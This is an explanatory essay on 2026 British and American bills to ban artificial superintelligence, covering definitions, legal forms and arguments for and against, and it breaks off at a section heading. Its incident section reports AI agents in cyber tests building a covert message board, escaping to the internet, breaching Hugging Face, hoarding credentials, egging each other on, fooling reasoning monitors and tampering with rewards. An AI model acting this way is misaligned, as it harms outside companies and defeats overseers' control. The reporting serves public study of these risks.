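# Forbidding the creation of artificial general intelligence except for important purposes: how a state could define and enforce the limit

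## What would it mean to forbid the creation of advanced AI?

Most laws on artificial intelligence concern what people do with it. A law against creating advanced AI would instead make it an offence to build systems that would equal or surpass human beings across most intellectual work, whatever their builders intended to use them for. For years, people discussed such a ban mostly in open letters and on conference panels. In September 2026, a British MP and two American lawmakers put forward bills in their legislatures to prohibit "artificial superintelligence". Neither bill has become law.

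Defining what such a law would forbid is harder than it looks, partly because developers build large AI models in stages.

### How a model comes into being

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights. The numbers start out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of fragments, using thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. This produces a file containing the adjusted numbers.

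A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. They use examples of good answers, people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and problems, such as coding tasks, where a program can check the result and reward success. Much of a model's skill as an agent, which is its ability to carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, comes from this second stage. When the model is then run, its weights normally stay fixed while chips use them to compute replies. Even with the same weights, a model can do more if it has more time to reason, a web browser and a hundred copies of itself to work with.

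A legislator could apply the word "creation" to any of these stages. Pretraining is the obvious candidate, since it has traditionally needed the most hardware in one place and would be the easiest stage for inspectors to notice. But if the law covered only pretraining, a developer could turn a lawful model into a forbidden one by training it further, even if another company had made the original. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a model of 1.1 trillion parameters that anyone may download. Phillips (2026) reported in *Call Me A Radical* that Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos invited users to fine-tune it, modify it and run it on their own machines. If one of those modifications produced a forbidden system, a court would have to decide whether Amazon or the user had created it. Covering further training as well would close this gap, but the law would then apply to many small firms and university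 groups. If it also covered running a model, it would apply to customers too.

Developers can forecast a model's average error fairly well from the compute they use to train it, but particular abilities often become apparent only in testing, or after release, when users find better ways to run the model. A ban that applies only once someone has shown a system to be superhuman would therefore take effect when the model already exists as a file that is easy to copy.

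Both bills of 2026 address this by covering more than one stage. The campaign group ControlAI's draft of the British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would prohibit the "development, deployment, and operation" of superintelligence. The American bill, as summarized by Sanders and Casar in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, extends to any system that someone could easily modify to give it the forbidden capabilities, which seems to include a model that needs only one more round of training to reach them. The American bill would also apply to existing systems. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a new federal agency would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their life and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

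Companies already treat the stages separately when they restrain themselves. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company would put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He also promised a 14-day wait before Anthropic used a new frontier model in research on that model's successors. The first promise concerns making a model and the second concerns one way of running it. (The news site Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) has Anthropic "halting" development of its most advanced models. The terms that Phillips gives amount to a delay.)

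### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system about as capable as a human across most intellectual tasks. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is a system well beyond human ability across most of them. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes AGI as a theoretical system that could equal human reasoning, and ASI as a theoretical next step that would surpass AGI.

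No agreed test exists for either, and it is already unclear whether anyone has reached the first step, AGI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its Astra model on the same day in September that the American sponsors announced their bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought Astra might qualify as AGI. If Brockman is right, AGI would already exist when a ban on creating it took effect, and lawmakers would have to say what should happen to the copies already running.

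The steps are also less separate than their names suggest, because AI systems have uneven abilities. The same model can be far better than most people at one task and worse than a child at another. By the time a system matches people at most tasks, it will probably be superhuman at many of them, so the first undisputed AGI may look to many observers like a partial ASI.

A ban on AGI also covers ASI, since any system that surpasses people across the board also equals them. Whether a ban on ASI also covers AGI depends on the drafting. The summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and a system that merely matches people is AGI on the ordinary definition. Three weeks later the Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described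 the bill's target as a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, which would leave out a system that only matches it. British usage can be just as loose. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that can outcompete humans at most cognitive and economically valuable tasks, which others would call AGI. The British bill defines the forbidden system by the danger it poses to the state rather than by comparison with people.

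If an AGI could do the work of AI researchers, it could help build its own successor, and the interval between AGI and ASI might be short. Engineers use the term recursive self-improvement for a process in which each generation of AI builds the next. Someone who wants only to prevent ASI may therefore conclude that the law has to stop AGI, or at least stop people from using AGI for AI research. Someone who doubts that the interval would be short has much less reason to accept a ban that covers AGI.

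### Four legal forms

A legislature that wants to restrict creation can do it in at least four ways.

- An outright ban, which no purpose can lift. Under the American bill no person or entity may develop or deploy superintelligence, and the sponsors' announcement lists no exceptions.
- A ban with exemptions, under which an authority may give leave, case by case, for a stated purpose. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, came to forbid the production of CFCs but for years allowed countries to seek permission to make some for asthma inhalers.
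- Licensing, under which the activity is lawful for anyone who meets published conditions. The American bill would treat advanced AI short of superintelligence in roughly this way: Roll Call describes rules under which firms would submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment.
- A moratorium, which ends on a date or when stated conditions are met. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) records a House bill that would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards on AI.

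Exemptions and licences both require official approval, but they place the burden of justification on different parties. An applicant who meets the conditions for a licence is entitled to it, and the authority needs a reason to refuse. An applicant for an exemption has no such entitlement, because the law already forbids the activity, and must show why the project's purpose justifies an exception.

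In practice, bans, moratoriums and licensing schemes can have the same effect. A licence with conditions that nobody can meet is effectively a ban, and so is a moratorium that lasts until an event that never happens. A ban that exempts everyone who asks is effectively a licensing scheme. It therefore makes sense to judge a bill by its conditions and by who decides whether an applicant has met them, rather than by its title.

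A single bill can also combine several forms. Landes (2026) complains in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that headlines conflate three requests: a temporary pause on advanced AI, a new agency to write rules and review models, and a permanent prohibition on superintelligence. "Permanent" here means only that the ban has no end date and that Congress would have to pass another law to undo it.

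The AI companies have mostly asked for something closer to licensing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman wrote on 30 November that progress past successive capability thresholds should require proof of sufficient safeguards. Miotti, ControlAI's founder, rejects that approach for superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argues that slowing progress toward superintelligence does nothing about the threat it would pose, though he wants other AI development to continue. The American sponsors make a similar exception. Casar has said that their bill would not pause all AI systems, and he praises medical breakthroughs.

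Rules on use differ from all four because they let people build any system and restrict only what is done with it afterwards. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, bars the use of AI for certain kinds of social scoring, but a company may still build a model capable of doing it. Other American proposals of 2026 also address use. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have a federal standards body publish guidelines on how to deploy AI agents safely, though Common Dreams points out that these would be voluntary.

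The argument for regulating use is that the same system can help a hospital and a hacker, and a rule can target the hacker without restricting the hospital. A ban on creation would prevent both uses. The main difficulty with regulating use is that a system may cause harm before it is released in any legal sense. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* recounts that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the systems of real companies. A rule that applied only from public release would not have covered that episode, but a broader rule that included a developer's internal use might have.

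### From an open letter to two bills

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the first widely noticed call to stop. Its open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Elon Musk both signed it. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause. The laboratories did not pause. In October 2025 another open letter, the Statement on Superintelligence, called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

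In Britain, the idea reached Parliament largely through ControlAI, which had begun lobbying politicians in late 2024. On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the government in a short debate about its plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government was not persuaded that there was a definite thing to prohibit. Three days earlier a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, had told the Lords that people still debated how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, also proposed a narrower measure, an amendment on an AI "kill switch", which the government rejected. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* promoted it as a chance to define superintelligence in law for the first time.

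An early step in Washington targeted data centers. The Senate version of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) dates from 25 March, and the House version followed in June. Within weeks of that summer's incidents with runaway agents, both countries had a bill that explicitly targeted superintelligence.

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. He did this under the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that gives backbenchers ten minutes to argue for a bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI wrote the text and, in its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, credits the help of Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. Besides the ban and new criminal offences, the bill would have ministers monitor and restrict precursors (the capabilities and resources that lead towards superintelligence) and seek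 an international agreement.

The government turned it down the same day. According to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026), the government did not think a ban was the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures on national security risks. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to reconsider. He did not adopt the bill, so it remained a backbench bill. Such bills get very little parliamentary time, and a single MP's objection can block one that the House has not had time to debate. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* says they very rarely become law. The second reading was scheduled for 13 November. Another MP, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, secured a debate for 19 November, which *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced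 AI* (Davies, 2026) describes as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI.

Burnham's view of the danger has since come closer to the campaigners'. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI able to improve itself without human direction would be a tipping point. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he proposes an international "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Its four guardrails cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use, but none of them forbids building any kind of AI.

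Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, sponsored the American bill. They announced it on 3 September and unveiled the legislation on 23 September. Opponents have drawn attention to its origins. RedState's hostile article *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) repeats a claim that ControlAI drafted the bill in London. The TIME report that it quotes in support says only that ControlAI wrote the British bill and "consulted on" the American one. Miotti adds that his group shared its own draft with congressional offices in both parties.

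The two versions, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, were still in committee when Landes wrote about them after the November elections. Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027, and one Democratic member, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, has since called for the pause, the regulator and the ban. The bill will no longer face a Republican leadership that doesn't want to take it up, but Landes doubts that Democrats would vote as a bloc for prison terms of up to 20 years, and Senate procedure lets a minority hold up most legislation. Donald Trump would also have to sign the bill, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto. In September, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

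On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and again demanded a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 have only weeks left. Sanders plans to reintroduce the legislation in January.

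## Why forbid it, and why not?

Supporters of a ban disagree about where the harm comes from. Some think a superintelligent system would be dangerous, or would itself suffer, just from being built and switched on. Others worry about who would own it. Most opponents think the harm lies in particular uses, such as fraud or hacking, and want the law to target those. If a system's existence is harmful, that is a fairly direct reason to forbid creating it. If the harm comes from use or ownership, a legislature could regulate that instead, and a supporter of the ban has to explain why doing so would fail.

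### Loss of control

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes the best-known argument for a ban in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. The argument has roughly these steps.

1. Nobody knows how to control an AI system much more capable than people.
2. Such a system could improve itself, copy itself and resist shutdown, so its makers might have no chance to correct a mistake.
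3. The mistake could strip every state of its sovereignty, and possibly end humanity.
4. Nobody should run a risk of that size without a means of control.

Therefore states should prohibit superintelligence before anyone succeeds in building it.

Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of the physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne points out that AI scientists have no such calculation. But this also means that nobody has shown the danger to be large, and the percentages that experts quote are judgements rather than measurements. Browne's other comparison seems stronger: a nuclear weapon needs someone to use it, while a superintelligent system would act for itself.

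This argument therefore places the harm in the system's existence, or more exactly in anyone's running it at all, even inside the laboratory.

Until 2026 the first premise rested mostly on theory and staged experiments. Supporters can now point to real break-ins.

### The incidents of July 2026

The most serious one began while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the models had ever solved. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do, and it gave them no direct internet access. They could install software only through Artifactory, a package manager that OpenAI hosted internally.

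OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May. Agents began using Artifactory as an improvised message board, leaving files there for other agents to read, and exploited a flaw in the software to reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an Artifactory outage in early July did not know about the board. They rebuilt the software, accidentally wiping the board, and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board and were online again.

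Over the next few days they found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and exploited previously unknown flaws in its systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day.

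The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI (2026), in its first statement on 21 July, described the models as "hyperfocused" on that narrow goal. Most of the agents already had the text string that counted as a solution, but they had read about the test online and reasoned that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

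Some of the agents' behaviour resembles what theorists of loss of control had predicted. In the Lords debate of January 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Strasburger warned of systems that learn to gather resources and influence because these help with their other goals (Hansard, 2026). At OpenAI, some agents drifted from their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group. One agent hesitated over attacking a real outside company, then went ahead when another posted "GO" on the board. Others refused to take part, and a few took steps to stop the transfer of private data.

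Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes tests dating back to April in which the company told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The incidents were therefore not escapes, though news reports often conflate them with OpenAI's. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third company and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

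In July Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. In September it withdrew that reading and added a fourth incident, from January. Its researchers had replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop seemed to be partly luck, since it continued the attack in most replays. Anthropic now describes the underlying faults as recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

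Senator Sanders's office cited the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, and a similar one at Meta, as reasons for the American bill, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

The developers reply that these were tests with the usual protections off. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is a good reply for present systems. The containment was poor, and OpenAI has since improved it.

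The incidents are less reassuring about stronger systems. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the target as simulated. A more capable model would presumably produce more persuasive reasoning. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight, and neither company reported a model that successfully resisted shutdown. Companies lost control of systems well short of superintelligence and then regained it, so the incidents support Browne's first premise much better than his second.

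The developers drew a more limited conclusion than Browne did. OpenAI put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward stage of training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to pace development together, which would slow work towards artificial general intelligence without forbidding its creation.

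### Machines that might suffer

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger offers a very different reason to forbid creation, in which the victims would be the machines. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. His reasoning is:

1. Nobody should risk a large and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reason.
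2. Conscious machines might suffer, and could one day far outnumber people.
3. Science has no good theory of consciousness, and no theory of suffering that applies to machines as well as animals, so nobody can calculate the risk.
4. Running an incalculable risk of this magnitude is wrong.

Metzinger therefore proposes stopping the research until people understand both consciousness and suffering much better. He would let new evidence shorten or extend the ban, so the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's objection to a permanent ban does not apply to his proposal.

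Here too, the harm lies in the system's existence. A machine in constant distress would be a moral disaster even if it served its users perfectly and nobody misused it. Metzinger suspects that companies might even find suffering useful, if it gave a system a motive to learn faster and the system could not switch that motive off.

Roman Krzanowski, in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024), rejects Metzinger's whole argument as a category error. He says Metzinger takes a fact about living creatures, that they suffer, and applies it to imaginary machines. This seems to misread Metzinger, who needs only the possibility that machines would suffer. Metzinger lists four conditions a system must meet before it can suffer: it must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, have states that feel bad, and be unable to recognise those states as mere representations. On his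 account, blocking any one of these conditions prevents suffering. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) interprets the conditions the same way, and adds that a conscious machine might flourish. Metzinger would answer that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, but he assumes that priority rather than arguing for it at length.

Tom McClelland, a Cambridge philosopher, has a more damaging objection. A rule against building systems that might be conscious requires people to agree on which systems those are, and McClelland (2026) points out in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* that they don't agree. Some experts confidently rule out consciousness in today's language models, while others think the question is open. Metzinger's ban might therefore cover nothing on the market or nearly everything.

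McClelland suggests asking about valence instead, that is, whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. He points out that we can know sharks do not experience colour without settling whether they are conscious, because their eyes cannot tell colours apart. Similarly, an AI system without valenced states could not suffer, whether or not it was conscious. Researchers could use ordinary means to investigate whether a system has such states.

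But the systems legislators have in mind may well fail this test. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, note that an experience may feel good or bad simply because it evaluates something, and agents evaluate actions and outcomes all the time. If so, many conscious AI agents would be able to suffer. Butlin and Lappas still want research on consciousness to continue under public commitments to restraint, partly because it could teach developers how to avoid building conscious systems by accident. Metzinger concedes that some such research is necessary and that it might produce the first artificial suffering.

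Metzinger's argument has a further limitation as a case for forbidding AGI or superintelligence. He sees no necessary link between intelligence and consciousness, so a fairly simple machine might suffer intensely while a superintelligent one felt nothing. A law based only on intellectual ability would miss the first machine and forbid the second, which Metzinger gives no reason to forbid. His argument supports a ban on creation, but with a different target from the bans in the 2026 bills.

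### Who would own it

Lord Strasburger thinks superintelligence would be dangerous even if engineers solved the control problem and it did what its owner wanted. A small group could use it to concentrate economic and political power, leaving most people "obsolete and politically powerless", and a state or company could use it to lock in a repressive regime for generations. Sanders expresses the same worry when he says that humanity's future cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

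The argument depends on two premises: whoever controls a superintelligence would gain an advantage that elections, courts and competitors could not check, and no available owner can be trusted with that advantage. If both are true, the safe course is for nobody to have a superintelligence. The argument would be much weaker if the system had a trustworthy owner, because the harm depends on who controls it.

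The obvious reply is that governments could break up the companies, tax them heavily, or take over the most powerful systems. But Strasburger's own examples of likely oppressors include states, which makes public ownership look doubtful. Another option is to spread the technology as widely as possible. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, responded to the break-in at his company by calling for broad access to AI "for every defender, everywhere". Wide access dilutes the power of any one owner, but it also gives attackers the same capabilities and makes it harder to recall a system that goes wrong.

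This argument is in some tension with Browne's, since an owner who cannot control a system cannot use it to rule anyone. But Browne's argument applies if superintelligence turns out to be uncontrollable, and Strasburger's applies if it turns out to be controllable, so progress on control alone cannot reassure someone who accepts both. Strasburger's argument gives weaker support for a ban on creation, however, because it depends on a political judgement that every other way of dividing the power would fail. A ban would also leave today's largest companies with the most capable lawful models, and would need an enforcement agency with considerable power of its own.

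### Benefits forgone

Lord Patel, a crossbench peer, argued in the January debate that a ban might slow medical research. Scientists still need to learn how the body's proteins cause or prevent disease, he said, and will not do so quickly unless AI continues to develop. He expected similar gains in energy and in managing climate change. The reasoning is that more capable systems would relieve a great deal of illness and hardship, so delay harms the people who would have benefited. On this view, the systems themselves are good and any harm comes from their use, so a state should tackle misuse directly instead of delaying the benefits.

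AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman at one task and can do little else, as another crossbencher, Lord Tarassenko, had pointed out earlier in the same debate. A state could therefore forbid general superintelligence and keep AlphaFold, which weakens the protein example.

That reply does not cover every case, because general models do useful work too. In 2026 they helped clean up after the summer's incidents. During OpenAI's review, its models found further flaws in Artifactory, and OpenAI reported them to the vendor. Hugging Face was already using open-source models to reconstruct the attack when OpenAI made contact. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further break-ins. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, far more than its staff could have read, so Anthropic had Claude review them.

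However, existing models did all of this work. A ban on superintelligence would sacrifice only what a much stronger system could add, and nobody knows how much that is. The loss would also vary by field. Delay would do more harm in medicine than in mathematics, because some patients would die before a cure arrived, while a late theorem would still be the same theorem. Patel's argument therefore depends mostly on medicine, but a narrow system can provide the benefit in his main medical example. Supporters of a ban add that a society can recover from slow progress but not from extinction. This argument is strong if the chance of catastrophe is substantial, but much weaker if it is remote, because deaths from delay are also irreversible.

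### Laws that already exist

Sam Raus, a writing fellow at Young Voices, argues in the conservative outlet Townhall that America already has the laws it needs. He says the harms people fear from AI, such as fraud, hacking, intellectual property theft and breaches of privacy, are already illegal whoever or whatever commits them, and legislators can fill particular gaps with narrow rules. He therefore thinks they should regulate what AI does rather than how intelligent it is. He adds that nobody can define superintelligence and that China would ignore a ban. The British government takes a similar view. Baroness Lloyd, speaking for it in the January debate, said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

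This argument assumes that all the harm comes from how AI is used, which seems right for most of what AI does today. It fits less well with the Hugging Face break-in, which Raus himself discusses. Hacking offences in Britain and America generally require a person who intended to gain access without permission, but OpenAI says no human directed the attack. Hugging Face might sue, and a legislature could make developers criminally liable for reckless testing, the kind of narrow amendment Raus allows for. But that rule would regulate development as well as use.

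Enforcement is another problem. Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer who opposes suppressing superintelligence, doubted that Ofcom, Britain's online regulator, could handle enforcement, because it already struggles with its existing duties. According to Hansard, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, told the Lords that rules on use fail altogether once a system surpasses human intelligence, because people "will have lost the ability to control it at all".

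Whether Raus is right depends on Browne's premises. Liability after the event deters people and compensates victims as long as there are courts, solvent defendants and surviving victims. Raus has the stronger argument for fraud, privacy breaches and even a large hacking attack. But a penalty would be useless after an irreversible disaster, so the law would have to apply earlier.

### Freedom of research

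Lord Stevenson objected briefly to a ban, saying that inquiry and discovery are deeply ingrained in human nature and that the state should not suppress the AI revolution. A fuller objection would begin with the value of knowledge, both for its own sake and for uses nobody can foresee. On this view, the state should punish people who misuse a discovery and leave the discoverer free. A ban on creation would instead stop a scientist from finding something out because somebody might later do harm with it.

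Lord Hunt had already offered the peers an answer, borrowed from Baroness Harding. In the 1980s, when scientists could keep human embryos alive for only two days, a committee led by Mary Warnock proposed a moral limit that barred experiments on them beyond 14 days. In Harding's view, the rule settled public concern and gave British embryology a competitive advantage. The precedent shows that a firm limit can coexist with a thriving science, although it is much easier to count days than to measure intelligence.

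Freedom of research has also never covered experiments that endanger people who have not agreed to take part. Publishing a theorem about learning algorithms puts nobody at risk, but Hugging Face, an outside company, suffered a break-in because of somebody else's experiment. If testing a powerful model can do that, it looks more like work with dangerous pathogens than like publishing a paper, so the case for letting the state limit it is stronger.

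The objection is more persuasive for safety research. To find out why models misbehave, Anthropic trained one on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's released models misbehaved less in the same cybersecurity simulations, which suggests that cheating during training is one source of the danger. A ban with a threshold low enough to cover dangerous models in general could make that experiment a crime.

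## Can a law say what the forbidden system is?

A ban on creating superintelligence needs a definition that a court can apply to a particular model, and everyday usage does not provide one. In September 2026 Donald Trump announced that his administration would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Used that way, the term covers even simple AI systems such as spam filters.

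Opponents such as Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, doubt that lawmakers can do much better. Drafters have still written definitions. Some define the system by comparing it with human beings, some by what it could do to the state, and some by requiring several traits at once.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful test case for these definitions because it is capable enough to make it unclear whether it meets them.

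### Better than people at what?

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition within three weeks. Their summary of 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". When they introduced the bill on 23 September, their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, described an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".

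An older bill falls between the two. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. Under its definition, a superintelligent system must, among other things, enable a device or software to "match or exceed" human performance across "most domains or tasks". The 2026 summary's phrasing is so close that Sanders and Casar's staff probably started from the older bill's wording.

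Suppose a statute lists 100 fields of intellectual work. One system matches skilled people in 60 fields, beats them in 30 and does worse in 10. Another beats them in 45 and does worse in the other 55.

| Wording | Equal in 60 fields, better in 30 | Better in 45 fields, worse in 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of 3 September 2026 | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| Release of 23 September 2026 | Lawful | Lawful |
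| Human comparison in S. 2938 | Meets it | Does not meet it |

So the new wording covers neither AGI in the usual sense nor a system that is far beyond people in many fields, but fewer than half. The second system might be the more worrying of the two if its 45 fields included weapons design and hacking.

The bill has two other ways to cover such a system. The first is another part of the definition, which covers an AI able to disempower humanity. This part also became narrower. The first summary mentioned "overthrowing or undermining" the US government, and the later release mentions only overthrowing it. A system that was very good at spreading false rumours about elections might undermine a government without being able to overthrow it. The second way is a separate list of precursor traits, any one of which would make a system unlawful even if it fell short of superintelligence.

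None of the three texts states which humans the system is compared with. Raus takes superintelligence to mean surpassing the smartest people alive. Someone else might choose the typical adult, or a competent professional in each field. This choice may matter more than the change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds". A strong language model may already exceed the typical adult in most academic fields, since most adults cannot solve a research-level mathematics problem or find a new flaw in a web browser. Hardly anyone would say it exceeds the best specialist in most fields.

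A definition that refers to "most domains" also requires a list of domains, and whoever writes the list can largely decide which systems the law covers. For example, counting algebra, geometry and statistics as three domains instead of counting mathematics as one can change whether a system meets the threshold.

These gaps matter little in S. 2938 because very little depends on its definition. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which would advise Congress on how to prevent or manage superintelligence. Both a developer's duty to take part and the fines of at least $1 million a day depend on how much compute the developer used in training. An official who misjudges whether a model is close to superintelligence would produce a poor report, whereas a jury that makes the same mistake under the Sanders-Casar bill could send an engineer to prison.

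### Does GPT-6 Astra match or exceed people?

A prosecutor could quote remarks by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. At a briefing before the launch, he said that people looking back for the moment when someone created AGI would choose about this time, and that "it might be about this model" (quoted in full in Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*). When asked whether OpenAI had reached AGI, he said that in his personal view it had, according to ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*.

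The defence could also quote Brockman, who called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Days before the launch, Sam Altman had reportedly described AGI as "a very poorly defined term". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) treats the whole announcement as marketing and points out that OpenAI and Microsoft once made AGI a key term of their contract, though they could not agree on what it meant. Brockman told the reporters that the term no longer triggers anything in that agreement.

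Which definition covers the system Brockman described also depends on what he meant by AGI. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is quite close to the narrower American wording of 23 September, since "outperform" means much the same as "exceeds" and both texts use "most". Even the narrower definition might therefore forbid the system if Brockman meant AGI in the Charter's sense, but only the wider one would cover it if he meant a system about as good as people.

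Test results are better evidence than a briefing, but they don't settle the question either. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* collects several. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. It scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. OpenAI also reports 98% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems.

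Most of these percentages do not show how a system compares with people. A court could not tell whether 59.3% on office work was above or below human level without knowing how office workers would score on the same tasks under the same conditions. To apply a statute of this kind, somebody would have to decide which people should take the tests and pay them to do it.

ARC-AGI-3 has a human baseline. It puts the player into an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions, and human testers solve essentially all of the environments. With a custom setup that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels. It scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which discards that reasoning after every move. The same model therefore performed better than humans or well below them, depending on the setup.

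The custom setup seems the fairer measure of what the system can do, because human players also remember their last move. The 3 September summary would probably have settled the matter, since it covers systems that someone can "easily" modify to have the forbidden capabilities, and changing the software around a model is easy. The 23 September press release omits that phrase from its description of the ban.

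ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even the higher score does not prove AGI, because the test environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world. Astra would probably fall within the wording of 3 September, because advanced mathematics, hacking, software and unfamiliar games already make a fairly broad range. A conviction under the wording of 23 September would be much harder, because the prosecution would have to prove that Astra meets the standard in a majority of domains, and the office-work scores leave a lot of room for doubt.

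### Power over the state

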